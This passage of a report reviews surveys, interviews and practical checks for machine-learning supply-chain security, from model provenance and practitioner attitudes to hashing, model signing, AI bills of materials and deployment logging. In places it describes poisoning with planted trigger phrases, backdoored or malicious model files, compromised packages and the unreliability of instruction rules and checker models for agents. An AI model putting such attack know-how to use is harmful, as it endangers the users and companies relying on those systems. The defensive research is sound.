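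This order of priorities makes some sense, because most shared models contain no attack, while a model that performs worse than its page claims causes problems for everyone who uses it. However, people often check performance and security in the same way. When documentation was missing, many consumers ran small tests of their own. Such a test can show that a model is slow or inaccurate, but loading the model to run the test may trigger any hostile code it contains.

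*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* suggests two reasons why developers keep adopting models that a public database has flagged. They may care more about performance and convenience, or they may not know about the warning when they choose. Because the study examined code rather than developers, it doesn't show which reason is more common.

### Checking where a model came from

Many shared models are modified versions of other models, so a consumer may want to confirm what the original was. Forty percent of the consumers in the 2026 survey relied for this on information from the platform, such as tags and the model card (the page that describes a model). About 35 percent used academic papers, and 24 percent used the organization's reputation. Only 14.7 percent audited the model or inspected its weights, and 11.6 percent did no checking. Producers used all these methods more often, but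 the methods ranked in the same order.

The most common method, relying on the model card and tags, is weak against a deliberate attack because the uploader writes the card and most of the tags. The attacker behind the fake Privacy Filter copied OpenAI's description. Reputation is better evidence if the account belongs to the organization it names. Hugging Face lets organizations prove this by showing that they control a web domain. When Jiang and colleagues checked, only 199 of 6,243 organizations (3.2 percent) had done so. They also found cryptographically signed changes, which help confirm who made a change, in 132 of 63,182 model repositories. These counts are several years old, and the shares may have risen since.

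Tracing a model's history beyond its immediate parent is harder, and fewer than a third of either producers or consumers had done it. About half the producers and 42 percent of the consumers said the information existed but was scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and papers. Many also said the original model's creators had not documented it.

Producers know their documentation has gaps. Only 22 percent said they fully documented more than 80 percent of the models they released, and nearly two-thirds said time pressure often or always got in the way. They also put some information where many consumers don't expect it. For example, 67.5 percent described training settings in the README file, while 42 percent of consumers expected to find them in a configuration file.

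Better-funded developers leave gaps too. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of models with downloadable weights, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards they proposed, and most met none. These standards concern the risks from a model's capabilities, not the safety of its files, but a careful buyer would also struggle to find information about those risks.

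The figures from Ajibode and colleagues are rough because only about 7 percent of the producers and 5 percent of the consumers they invited took part, and respondents may have described their habits as more careful than they are.

### How companies decide

Larger companies can involve lawyers and security staff in the choice. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a September 2025 meeting of ten practitioners from eight companies, who found it hard to decide which outside models to trust. Their companies often relied on supplier agreements and internal checks, and also considered where the data would be stored and whether the legal department approved.

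An agreement with a company that sells access to a model lets the buyer demand answers and perhaps compensation, but it offers little protection when the model is a free download from a stranger. The practitioners also said that developers choose most software components themselves and security teams usually step in only after a scanner reports a problem. A team that handled models the same way would learn of a malicious file after someone had loaded it.

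*S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that a similar meeting a year earlier left basic questions open. Participants asked whether companies should keep their own store of models instead of relying on Hugging Face, how anyone could know that a copy of Llama on the hub was really Llama, and which of a model's files a hash should cover. A hash of the weights alone would not detect a changed configuration file or an added script. The participants' companies cared enough about supply-chain security to send people to the meeting, so the average team has probably thought about these questions less.

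## Interviews about why models go undefended

Few practitioners in the surveys had defended a model against attacks specific to machine learning, but they had little opportunity to explain why in the questionnaires. Researchers looked for the reasons in three interview studies, published in 2020, 2022 and 2023. They interviewed staff at mostly large organizations, people at small European companies, and data scientists and engineers on a freelancing website.

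### Organizations without the right tools

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Microsoft researchers Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues asked 28 organizations how they protected their models. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and most worked in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. At each organization, the researchers interviewed the developer who led model building and the person responsible for securing its computers, who were sometimes the same person.

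Of the 25 organizations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, but the detailed results support 22 of 25, because three government organizations did not properly answer the question. Five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

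Security staff mostly could not detect or investigate attacks on models. An ordinary company computer's operating system can log when a program starts, and analysts can later search the logs for anything unusual. The analysts had no comparable records for machine-learning systems. If the retailer's model began to approve refund scams, an analyst could find out who had logged in to the server, but perhaps not which messages the model had received or which version had answered them.

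Many analysts also assumed that the algorithms in Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch had already withstood attacks, because large companies publish these libraries. Some organizations rented their models from a cloud provider and expected the provider to make them robust. Such trust is more reasonable for ordinary software, where a well-tested library usually has fewer dangerous bugs. Even a library without bugs can train a model that is easy to fool, because the weakness comes from what the model learned.

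When the researchers asked which single attack would do the most harm, ten organizations chose poisoning and six chose model theft. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain or on software dependencies, the route the LiteLLM attackers used six years later. Each organization could pick only one attack, so some may still have worried about dependencies. The published answers add up to 29, one more than the number of organizations, so at least one of the counts is wrong.

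### Practitioners who drew their pipelines

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) examines how practitioners picture an attack. The researchers interviewed 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees, for about 40 minutes each. Each participant described a project, drew its pipeline on a digital whiteboard and marked where an attacker might strike. The interviewers then described attacks from the research literature and asked where they would fit in the drawing.

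When discussing attacks on models, participants often ended up describing ordinary break-ins. One, asked about evasion, said the attacker would need to know where the company deployed its model and which keys it used. Another thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although poisoned data could also come from user uploads. A third took "backdoor" to mean a malicious Python module.

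That third participant misunderstood the term but named a real danger. Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether companies should treat the two kinds of security separately. Confusing them is harmful when it leads someone to choose the wrong defense. For example, a cryptographic key won't stop a customer from rewording a scam.

Participants treated ordinary attacks as more serious than attacks on models. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned an ordinary defense, such as passwords or encryption, and the other two mentioned no defense. Eight of the 13 also mentioned something that would make an attack on the model harder, but they had often adopted it for another reason. For example, one company retrained its model on inputs that had produced low-confidence predictions because this improved accuracy.

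Interviewees were also skeptical about attacks on models, but not about break-ins. Seven questioned whether real attackers had the motive or the ability, and four said that protecting the model was the job of someone else, such as a client or another team. One participant, whose company let users upload images, wasn't worried about poisoning because the company had not seen much of it, though a successful poisoning attack might be hard to detect. Another, who worked in cybersecurity, had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for partly automated fraud, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for what they were doing.

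These practitioners thought about whole workflows, whereas academic papers usually examine one model in isolation. Eleven explained their project as a sequence of steps, and six described several models or several pipelines. In a chain of models, an input that fools the first also changes what the second receives, so testing either model alone could miss the attack. The practitioners' view was closer to how attackers got in during 2026, through packages, configuration files and servers around the model.

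A broad view did not always help participants identify threats. When the researchers asked one participant for a specific threat, the participant said threats were everywhere, inside and outside the company, which is too vague to help anyone decide what to protect first.

Education made little visible difference. Nine of the 14 people who filled in the background questionnaire had a doctorate, and 12 had attended lectures or seminars on machine learning. One who reported extensive training in adversarial machine learning seemed to think that poisoning affected only neural networks. Another, who reported none, correctly explained that someone could copy the company's model by sending it 100,000 images and training a new model on its outputs.

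The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says they took place remotely because of COVID-19, so the year must be wrong. Either way, they predate the spread of chatbots built on language models.

### No exposure in courses or at work

Mink and colleagues asked what stops practitioners from defending their models. They recruited 21 people through the freelancing website Upwork and paid them $89 each for a 90-minute interview. The job posting did not mention security, so the study was less likely than the surveys to attract people already interested in security. The interviewers also asked about each person's work before raising the subject. Nearly half of the participants did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented a defense against it. The researchers sorted the obstacles into three groups: a lack of exposure to the subject, an inability to assess the risk,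 and problems in how companies organize their work.

Participants mostly learned what a project, employer or degree required, which almost never included adversarial machine learning. Only one recalled considering it as part of an assigned task. This person worked for a defense contractor and had to explain the threat to the contractor's data suppliers. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. One engineer had earned security certificates because large clients wanted them, but the researchers knew of no certificate in adversarial machine learning.

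Three participants had learned about machine-learning security at university, all in master's programs. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defense in concrete terms. Others had heard about attacks by chance from podcasts or social media, which also covered attacks more than defenses. Research papers had the details, but one data scientist had to read a paper three or four times to understand it, and others could not see how to use the ideas in a product.

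Colleagues could have filled the gap, since participants relied on them for advice about what to read and how to build things. But only the defense contractor's employee had colleagues who specialized in machine-learning security. Another participant's company held lunchtime talks on unfamiliar subjects, though the participant could not recall one about security.

Some participants saw no connection between computer science and cybersecurity, which one called "completely separate fields." Others became interested as soon as the interviewer explained that attackers could target a model, so a short explanation might have been enough to get them started.

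### No means of assessing the risk

All the participants knew how to measure a model's accuracy, but only one had tested a model for weaknesses to adversarial attacks before release. One team lead offered colleagues a treat if they could break a new model with any input. This is close to a search for evasion attacks, and it suggests that the team cared about robustness. But teams that tested by hand mostly tried odd formats, negative numbers and complicated sentences, which resemble an honest user's mistakes more than deliberate attacks.

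None of the participants monitored a running model for attacks. Some waited for clients to complain about errors, but a client who exploits an error to commit fraud will not report it.

Two cases show how a reasonable person can misjudge the risk. In the first, an engineer worked at a contracting company that let outsiders' programs query its models through an API. The engineer knew about evasion and found it worrying, but believed that an attacker would first have to get deep into the company's internal servers and databases. Anyone who got that far could do much worse things, so evasion seemed a minor problem.

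An attacker can find a misleading input through queries alone, so the premise is false, although the conclusion follows from it. Stronger back-end protection would not stop someone who uses the access the company gives its customers.

This engineer took some care over security, holding the certificates that clients wanted and sometimes comparing the company's current data with data from a month earlier to look for changes. Such a comparison could reveal a large shift but would probably miss 50 altered inputs among 100,000 normal ones.

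The second case is a data scientist and manager with seven years of experience who worked on models for a bank. The models used sensitive financial data to predict property prices, credit scores and similar values, and clients could submit inputs and see the results. The manager worried most about data breaches but felt protected because an attacker would face the security team first.

A security team can keep out people who have no account, but a dishonest client has one and can use it for membership inference or model extraction. Each query looks like normal business, so a firewall lets it through. Preventing leaks of training data takes measures designed for models, such as differential privacy.

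The manager also described the security team as relatively isolated and said the two teams had never worked on a project together. The manager was therefore relying on a team that may not have known what the models did or who could query them.

Mink and colleagues showed that both practitioners had misunderstood the threat. They did not attack either company's models, so they did not show how easily an attacker could have fooled the first company's models or how much the bank's models would have leaked.

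### Nobody assigned to the task

Only one participant's organization had a team for defending models. Some of the other participants took responsibility themselves, like the engineer who removed private information from a dataset without being asked. Others did only what their role required and assumed that the security programmer, the IT department, the web developers or the company's owner was responsible for protecting the model, though those people might not have known this was expected of them.

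Dividing the work among teams also causes a problem with poisoning, because the attack enters at one stage of the pipeline and does its damage at another. A data engineer said that the data team knew little about the models others would build. Data scientists did not know how other people had collected or checked the data. One just received it from the client and trained on it. Several participants thought their data was safe because it was internal, but did not know whether anyone had protected it.

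Suppose the retailer grows and splits its three-person team into separate data, model and security teams. Suppose also that a fraudster tries the trick described earlier, planting an odd phrase in harmless complaints and later using it in a refund request.

| Team | What it sees | What it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Harmless complaints with correct labels | What the model will learn from the phrase |
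| Model | A model that passes its accuracy test | Who wrote the complaints, and which phrase to test |
| Security | A customer with a valid account sending a message | That the phrase was in the training data |

Each team could do its job properly and still miss the attack, because recognizing it would require connecting the complaints, the model's behavior and the refund request, which might be months apart.

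Putting everyone back in one team would not be enough to protect models, because someone who sees every step of a pipeline also needs to know what to look for and have time to look. Bieringer and colleagues interviewed people at small companies, many of whom could describe a whole pipeline, but some of them still could not say where an attacker would strike.

### What 21 interviews can show

A single interview can establish that an obstacle exists. The contractor's account is good evidence of one because it describes a false belief and how that belief led the engineer to dismiss an attack. A general complaint about lack of time is weaker evidence, since people may give it as an excuse.

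The interviews cannot show how common each obstacle is. None of the 21 participants monitored their models for attacks, but the true share of practitioners who do could plausibly be as high as 13 percent even if the sample had been random, because 21 people drawn at that rate would include no one who did about 5 percent of the time (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). The sample was not random, however. Most participants were young men, and freelancers may have less contact with a company's security staff than permanent employees do.

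Bieringer and colleagues stopped recruiting when new interviews raised no new themes, as did Mink and colleagues. This suggests that both groups had heard most of what people like their participants would say, but people elsewhere may face different obstacles. Two multinational companies refused to take part in the study by Bieringer and colleagues after assessing the risk, and the Microsoft researchers interviewed no startups.

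The agreement between the three studies is stronger evidence than the size of any one of them. In all three, practitioners knew little about defending models and expected someone else to do it. The researchers recruited in different ways and from different kinds of workplace, so these two problems are unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one sample.

Mink and colleagues asked only about defenses specific to machine learning, so their results can't explain why a team would install unpinned packages or load a pickle file from a stranger.

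### Whether ignorance is the main cause

According to Mink and colleagues, people most often blame the lack of defenses on a lack of knowledge. Their interviews provide some support for this, since nearly half of the 21 participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning. But at least 11 had heard of it, and at least ten of those had implemented no defense.

Some of these ten or more people may have known little beyond the name. People can also know about attacks without knowing how to stop them. Many participants said they would look for a ready-made defense in a Python package or a cloud service, but none knew of a suitable tool. Several free toolkits for testing models already existed, so lack of knowledge was part of this obstacle too. But the toolkits did not fully meet the need, because participants wanted protection built into the libraries they already used.

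Lack of time was a separate obstacle to defending models. One engineer said that project deadlines were so short that nobody had the time or energy to develop defenses. Money was also an obstacle. The defense contractor's employee estimated that adequate protection would take three or four highly paid specialists and cost millions of dollars a year, which few small companies could afford.

Some defenses also make a model less accurate. One participant thought customers would accept this if the threat could ruin the whole project. Another, an analyst, said a bank would not, because errors cost it money, and that the security staff should adapt instead.

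The bank could have a good argument. Suppose that a model assesses 100,000 loan applications a year and a defense lowers its accuracy from 95 to 94 percent. That adds 1,000 errors, which cost 200,000 dollars if each one costs 200 dollars. If a successful attack would cost 2 million dollars, the defense is worth having only if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by more than

200,000 / 2,000,000 = 10 percentage points.

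The bank's staff can't make this comparison if they have no idea how likely an attack is. They would know the cost of the defense but could only guess at its benefit, so they would usually decide against it.

A weakness of this evidence is that only one participant had ever implemented a defense. Most of the others were therefore predicting the obstacles they would face, and some had learned about the attacks only minutes earlier.

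*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test, because the 35 IBM developers interviewed had all built AI agents and already tried to reduce their product's risks. Complete ignorance therefore could not explain the difficulties they described.

| Obstacle | Developers who described it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Extra engineering work | 22 |
| Protective measures that work inconsistently | 17 |
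| Risks that seemed to be someone else's responsibility | 15 |
| Lack of mature protective measures | 13 |
| Worse performance by the agent | 12 |
| Competing business priorities | 10 |
| No good way to assess the risk | 10 |
| Time pressure | 9 |

These numbers come from open conversations, so a developer who did not mention an obstacle may still have faced it. The risks included wrong answers and slow responses as well as attacks. Even so, the list closely resembles the one from the freelancers, and these developers were describing experience rather than making predictions.

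Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations. All of them said the security of their AI systems was important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst considered phishing and malware the main threats and thought attacks on models looked futuristic. The incidents of 2026 suggest that these priorities were reasonable.

Ignorance is therefore probably the first obstacle for many practitioners, but it does not seem to be the main one. A course could have corrected the contractor's mistake about the back end, but the contractor would still have needed a defense that worked, time to install it, and a manager willing to accept its cost.

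### What language models and agents have changed

Developers of agents seem more aware of attacks than the practitioners in the earlier studies. Ten of the 35 IBM developers mentioned threats to the tools and data their agents could reach, and 14 worried that an agent would leak private or proprietary information. One had found during testing that an attacker could take over the computer running the agent. These dangers may be easier to grasp than poisoning, because anyone can type a hostile instruction and watch what the agent does.

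More of them had also taken defensive measures. Eleven filtered their agents' inputs or outputs, and nine restricted the data or tools an agent could use. For example, one agent could not combine a confidential sales database with Google Search, because a search query might reveal the data.

The contrast with the freelancers is partly due to recruitment. Lee and colleagues sought developers who had already worked on risks, and IBM had an ethics board and software for overseeing AI. The participants also worried more about some threats than others. The researchers identified ten kinds of risk in the interviews, but none was poisoned training data or a tampered pretrained model, although every agent depended on a model.

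Responsibility is as unclear as before. One developer said "I'm the tech guy" and left regulatory concerns to the organization. Another developer faced a supply-chain problem within a single company. The developer's agent depended on another team's tool, which had a security flaw. That team did not consider the flaw a priority, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround.

Outside suppliers are even harder to check. Some of the 15 participants interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) could not assure clients that their AI systems were secure because their own vendors had given them no such assurance. The organizations that rented models in 2020 had expected the provider to take care of security, while these participants recognized that they could not verify it.

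Making someone responsible for finding a model's weaknesses does not remove the other obstacles to defending it. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. The red teamers met resistance and inertia in their organizations, and some problems came to light only after release.

Developers can now use published methods to assess the risks of a language-model system, but these methods have gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three of them on a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The methods found different threats and gave limited help with supply-chain risks. A team that used only one could wrongly believe it had covered everything. The researchers did the analysis themselves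 and then asked seven of the company's developers to review it, so the trial does not show how well the developers would have used the methods on their own.

Agents have also introduced a new difficulty because many of the protective measures depend on language models. A developer may write rules into the agent's instructions or have a second model check the first one's work. Either measure can fail unpredictably, and one IBM developer said that rules an agent can break are not really constraints. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) likewise reports that developers often leave security to the model through vague instructions, or to users who cannot fully judge the risks.

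Limiting what an agent can do is more dependable, but it makes the agent less useful. Developers of older models faced a similar choice when a defense lowered accuracy. The loss can be larger for agents, because customers want them for their ability to use many tools without supervision.

At the September 2025 meeting described by Rahman and colleagues, participants said that many junior engineers rely on AI to write code and often lack a basic understanding of networks and build systems, which makes security risks harder to explain to them. This is only the participants' impression. If they are right, fewer practitioners will understand what a malicious package can do during installation, even as more of them hear about prompt injection.

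## Security checks to add to data, code, models and deployment

Many of the practitioners interviewed wanted protection built into the tools they already used. Such protection exists for several of the 2026 attacks, sometimes as a single setting. Other checks take days of work, and some have little evidence to support them.

### Data

A team should record where each batch of data came from, when it collected the batch and what it changed afterward. Suppose the retailer's team learns in June that someone flooded a review site with planted comments in March. The record lets the team delete everything it has taken from that site since March and retrain, instead of having to keep or discard all its scraped text. A record doesn't stop poisoning, and Batzolis and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter it to disguise poisoned data. People who can edit the data should therefore not be able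 to edit the record.

The team should also hash each file when it collects the data, store the hashes elsewhere, and compare them before each training run. This catches swapped images like those in the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, and any edits by an intruder. It can't catch poison that was in the file from the start.

Access limits matter most for labels. A contractor needs to read the assigned messages and choose labels, but not to edit the messages or change other people's labels. The team can also relabel a random sample of each contractor's work, which is good at finding widespread sabotage but can easily miss a few targeted changes. If a contractor has mislabeled 500 of 10,000 messages, a sample of 200 should contain about ten bad labels. With only 50 mislabeled, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37 percent.

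To screen new training data, Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping a set of verified clean examples equal to at least 10 percent of the training data and quarantining anything that differs too much from it. For 50,000 messages, someone would have to verify 5,000, which takes 25 hours at 200 an hour. They did not test the rule. It might catch a flood of strange text, but it would probably miss an odd phrase that a fraudster plants in ordinary complaints.

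### Code

Pinned packages and a lock file keep out malicious new releases like those of LiteLLM. They don't help if the pinned version was already malicious, and they keep old flaws in place. A team that pinned Transformers at version 5.2 would still have the configuration flaw that Hugging Face fixed in 5.3.0. Teams that pin packages therefore need to schedule regular updates, with the cooldown PyPI recommends and an exception for urgent security fixes.

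Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a leak. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 search that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens. Anyone who found a working token with upload rights could have published models under its owner's name. A token that expired after an hour would probably have been useless by the time someone found it, but malware inside the release process could still use one before it expired.

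The process that tests code should also be separate from the one that releases it. Tests run a lot of outside software, including scanners, so the test process should hold no keys for publishing or for the live website. The release process can then take the tested files, check their hashes and publish them. The attack on LiteLLM succeeded because a compromised scanner ran where it could reach a publishing token.

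Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on Ultralytics that also went through the project's own releases. Attackers used a template-injection flaw, which lets outside text run as code, to publish versions of the company's image-recognition package that mined cryptocurrency. Developers noticed that the package on PyPI differed from the public source code. A project can run that comparison automatically before each release, but it won't help if the attacker has also changed the source code.

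### Models

Before downloading a model, an engineer should check that the account belongs to the organization it names, preferably by following a link from the organization's website. This check would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over the real account.

The engineer should then pin the model to one exact revision of the repository instead of requesting the newest. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how services commonly download the model again each time a new copy of the service starts, using an address whose contents can change. A restarted service could therefore load a different model from the one the team tested and approved. Pinning the Mir2k models would have kept the original harmless template, but it would also have kept the malware hidden in the file.

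Weights-only formats and restricted loading options block the simplest way for a model file to run hostile code, and a scanner catches many of the remaining malicious files. The laboratory tests showed that neither defence stops every attack, so the first load should take place on an isolated machine, such as a virtual machine with no passwords, customer data or internet connection. A malicious program there would have little to steal and no way to send it out. The program may do nothing until the model reaches the live server, so that server should also be able to contact only the addresses it needs.

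In behavioral tests, the retailer's team would measure the model's accuracy on its own messages, try reworded scams, and search the answers for links or commands that nobody asked for. Such a search would have caught the PowerShell in the Mir2k models' answers, but it can't find a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test messages. Batzolis and colleagues note that a model may behave well at full precision but differently after compression, so the team should test the exact version that customers will use.

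### How model signing works

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that publishers should sign their models, and they released software for doing so. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, later turned the file format into a standard. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
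2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the list with a private key, which only the publisher has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
4. The publisher uploads the signature file with the model, without changing the model's own files.
5. Before loading the model, the user's software checks the signature, computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the list. If anything differs, it should refuse to load the model.

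If an attacker changes one line of the configuration file, the file's hash no longer matches the list. If the attacker updates the list to match, the list no longer matches its signature. The attacker can sign the new list with another key, but the signature is then no longer the original signer's.

This last check works only if the user knows whose signature to expect. The safest place to find out is the publisher's own website. Another option, known as trust on first use, is to accept whoever signed the first version and raise an alarm if the signer changes. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries, lists this method among the ways to decide which signer to expect. The method fails if the first download was already a fake.

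Publishers have often lost or leaked private keys, so Meiklejohn and colleagues use Sigstore, a free signing service that avoids long-term keys. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft and receives a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that links a temporary key to that account. The software signs the model, records the signature in a public log and no longer needs the key. If a thief signs a model with a stolen account, the real owner can see the entry in the log, provided someone is monitoring it.

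Signing takes little time for most models. On a server with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues needed 1.5 seconds to hash and sign the 30 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B. The 2.3 terabytes of Llama-3.1-405B took 32 minutes, almost all of it spent hashing. Checking a signature requires the same hashing plus about 6 milliseconds. An ordinary computer that reads 500 megabytes a second would need about a minute to check the smaller model.

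The timing of the check also affects how much it delays delivery. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads added less than 0.1 percent to the delivery time, whereas a separate pass afterward added up to 53 percent. But someone could change the files after the check and before the model loads. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition for AI security, therefore recommends checking as close to loading as possible.

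The signature should cover everything that affects the model's behavior. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, signing only the weights leaves an attacker free to change the templates and configuration. Signing the whole bundle and checking it when the model runs prevents the wrapper attack the paper describes. The software should also reject any file the signature doesn't cover, or an attacker could add a script.

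### Why a signed model can still be harmful

A valid signature proves that whoever controls a certain key or account signed exactly these files, which establishes their origin and integrity. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot learn from it what the model does or how the publisher made it.

Signing a model helps against impostors and against tampering after release, but a team still has to decide whether it trusts the signer. If a publisher unknowingly trains on poisoned data and signs the result, the signature protects the backdoored weights from changes. A criminal can also sign a malicious pickle file with a signature that is valid for the criminal's own account.

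Any change to the model requires a new signature. When the retailer's team fine-tunes a model, the publisher's signature no longer matches the weights, so the team has to sign its own version.

The same problem affects quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save space. People often run these models on their own computers, and someone other than the original developer usually makes them. Whoever makes the smaller file can sign it, but the signature doesn't prove that the file is a faithful copy of the original.

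A skeptical user could repeat the compression and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF model repositories in August 2026. None recorded everything needed for an exact comparison, partly because the format has no field for the software settings that affect the result. By contrast, independent rebuilds can reproduce more than 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux.

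Missing information seems to be a larger obstacle to reproducing compressed models than the mathematics. In a trial with four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published details alone. After they supplied a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the precision used for each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a common type of processor. Until publishers record these details, a team that needs a compressed model can download the signed original and compress it itself.

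### A bill of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's components. A version for AI also lists models and datasets, and may include licenses and training details. If someone reports a flawed package or a poisoned dataset, a company can search its lists for the affected products. Having the list can shorten this search from days to minutes, though it doesn't block an attack.

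*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) explains why an ordinary list of software components is not enough for AI. A model's behavior depends on its data, and each round of fine-tuning adds to its history, so an accurate list may become outdated when the team retrains the model.

Publishers often leave out the information that such a list needs. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face and found that the metadata listed training datasets for only 7.1 percent of them and the model that the publisher started from for 29.6 percent. Some of the others were trained from scratch and had no earlier model to list, but nearly every trained model has training data to list.

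A bill of materials can have every required field filled in and still contain false values, as *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) points out. The generator used in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) takes its information from the model's public page and configuration. If a team ran such a tool on the fake Privacy Filter, the resulting list would contain claims copied from OpenAI.

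Batzolis and colleagues add that attackers can forge these lists, and that very detailed ones may help attackers choose a target. Signing a list would show who wrote it, but the author could still be mistaken or lying.

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way to make claims about training data easier to check. A publisher would release a short cryptographic commitment to its list of training data and could later prove whether a particular item was on the list without revealing the rest. This would settle some disputes, but it wouldn't prove that the publisher had trained the model on that list. Proofs of the training itself exist, but as of 2025 nobody had shown that they could work for large models at a reasonable cost.

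### Deployment

Access control determines who can reach the model server, replace the model or read stored messages. The retailer's customers need only the chat window. Each program should have its own credentials, limited to the data it uses, so an attacker who breaks into one program can't use them to take everything. These limits would have reduced the damage in the Marimo and Hugging Face intrusions, but they don't stop a customer from misusing the chat window.

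Rate limits make it harder to copy a model or search for an input that fools it, but an attacker can get around them by using more accounts. Sharif, in a draft for an internet standard, mentions a campaign reported in February 2026 that used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to extract a leading model's abilities. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 100 a day would not have stopped an attacker who spread those exchanges evenly over a week. A company also has to make new accounts harder to create and look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

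For each request, the team should log the time, account, message, answer and model version. If the model starts approving refund scams, the team could use the log to find when this began and whether the messages shared a phrase. Logs contain private messages, so the team should restrict access to them and delete them after a set time. The model server should be able to add entries but not erase them, so that an intruder on the server can't remove the evidence.

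Rollback means returning to an earlier version that worked. The team needs to keep the old weights with the matching tokenizer, configuration and code, and to practice the switch before an emergency. Zhang and colleagues also recommend preparing a "safe mode" model that puts security ahead of performance. Rollback quickly removes a bad update, but the previous version may contain the same backdoor. Stolen passwords also still work after a rollback, so the team has to replace them.

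### How Zhang and colleagues tested SecMLOps

SecMLOps, published in January 2026, covers most of these practices, but its experiments tested only a few. Zhang and colleagues applied the framework to a system that detects pedestrians in street images, using 2,975 images for training and 500 for validation.

All four defenses in the experiments changed how the model learned. One mixed patches from different images, and another stopped training when results on the validation images no longer improved. The third was adversarial training, and the fourth was distillation, which transferred what one model had learned to another.

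The researchers measured the miss rate, the share of pedestrians the system failed to detect, averaged over several levels of false alarms. In the poisoning attack, they moved a pedestrian's marked position onto another object, such as a tree, with a probability of 10 percent. The other attacks made small changes to the images given to the finished model. FGSM makes the change in one step, while DeepFool searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

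| Attack | Miss rate without defenses | Miss rate with defenses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defenses helped a great deal under attack but made the system slightly worse the rest of the time. Whether they are worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. If *p* is the probability that someone has poisoned the labels in this way, the expected miss rates are equal when

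9.9 + 11.8*p* = 11.4 + 1.4*p*,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.14. Considering poisoning alone, the defenses would reduce the expected number of missed pedestrians only if the chance of such an attack was above 14 percent. The possibility of altered images strengthens the case for them.

The true loss in performance may be larger. In a separate comparison, adversarial training at the same strength raised the final miss rate from 11.3 to 16.35 percent, and doubling the strength raised it to 23.65 percent. Processing time per image also rose from 39 to 47 milliseconds, which reduces the maximum speed from about 26 images a second to 21. Monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12 to 15 percent more processor time.

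These results support a combination of training methods on one image system. They provide little evidence about the framework's eight roles or its rules for signatures, access control, rate limits and rollback, which the experiments did not test. Zhang and colleagues warn that their settings could be counterproductive in other fields, so the retailer's team can't assume the same methods would protect a model that reads messages.

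### How many people use these checks

Some large publishers now sign their models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalog. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, says that Kaggle's upload software creates signatures and its servers check them.

Signing is much rarer on Hugging Face than in ordinary software. Meiklejohn and colleagues put the share of Hugging Face models with signed changes below 2 percent, while *Claimed or Attested? (2026)* found signatures on 17.59 percent of 5.87 billion recorded code changes in ordinary software. The first figure counts models and the second counts changes, and developers who sign tend to care more about security than others, but signing is clearly far from universal even in software.

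Signatures help only if someone checks them. Kliukovkin reports that teams still have to set up these checks themselves when they deploy a model, and has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a widely used system for running models. KServe had not adopted the proposal by July 2026. According to Maruseac, PyTorch may one day check signatures before loading a model.

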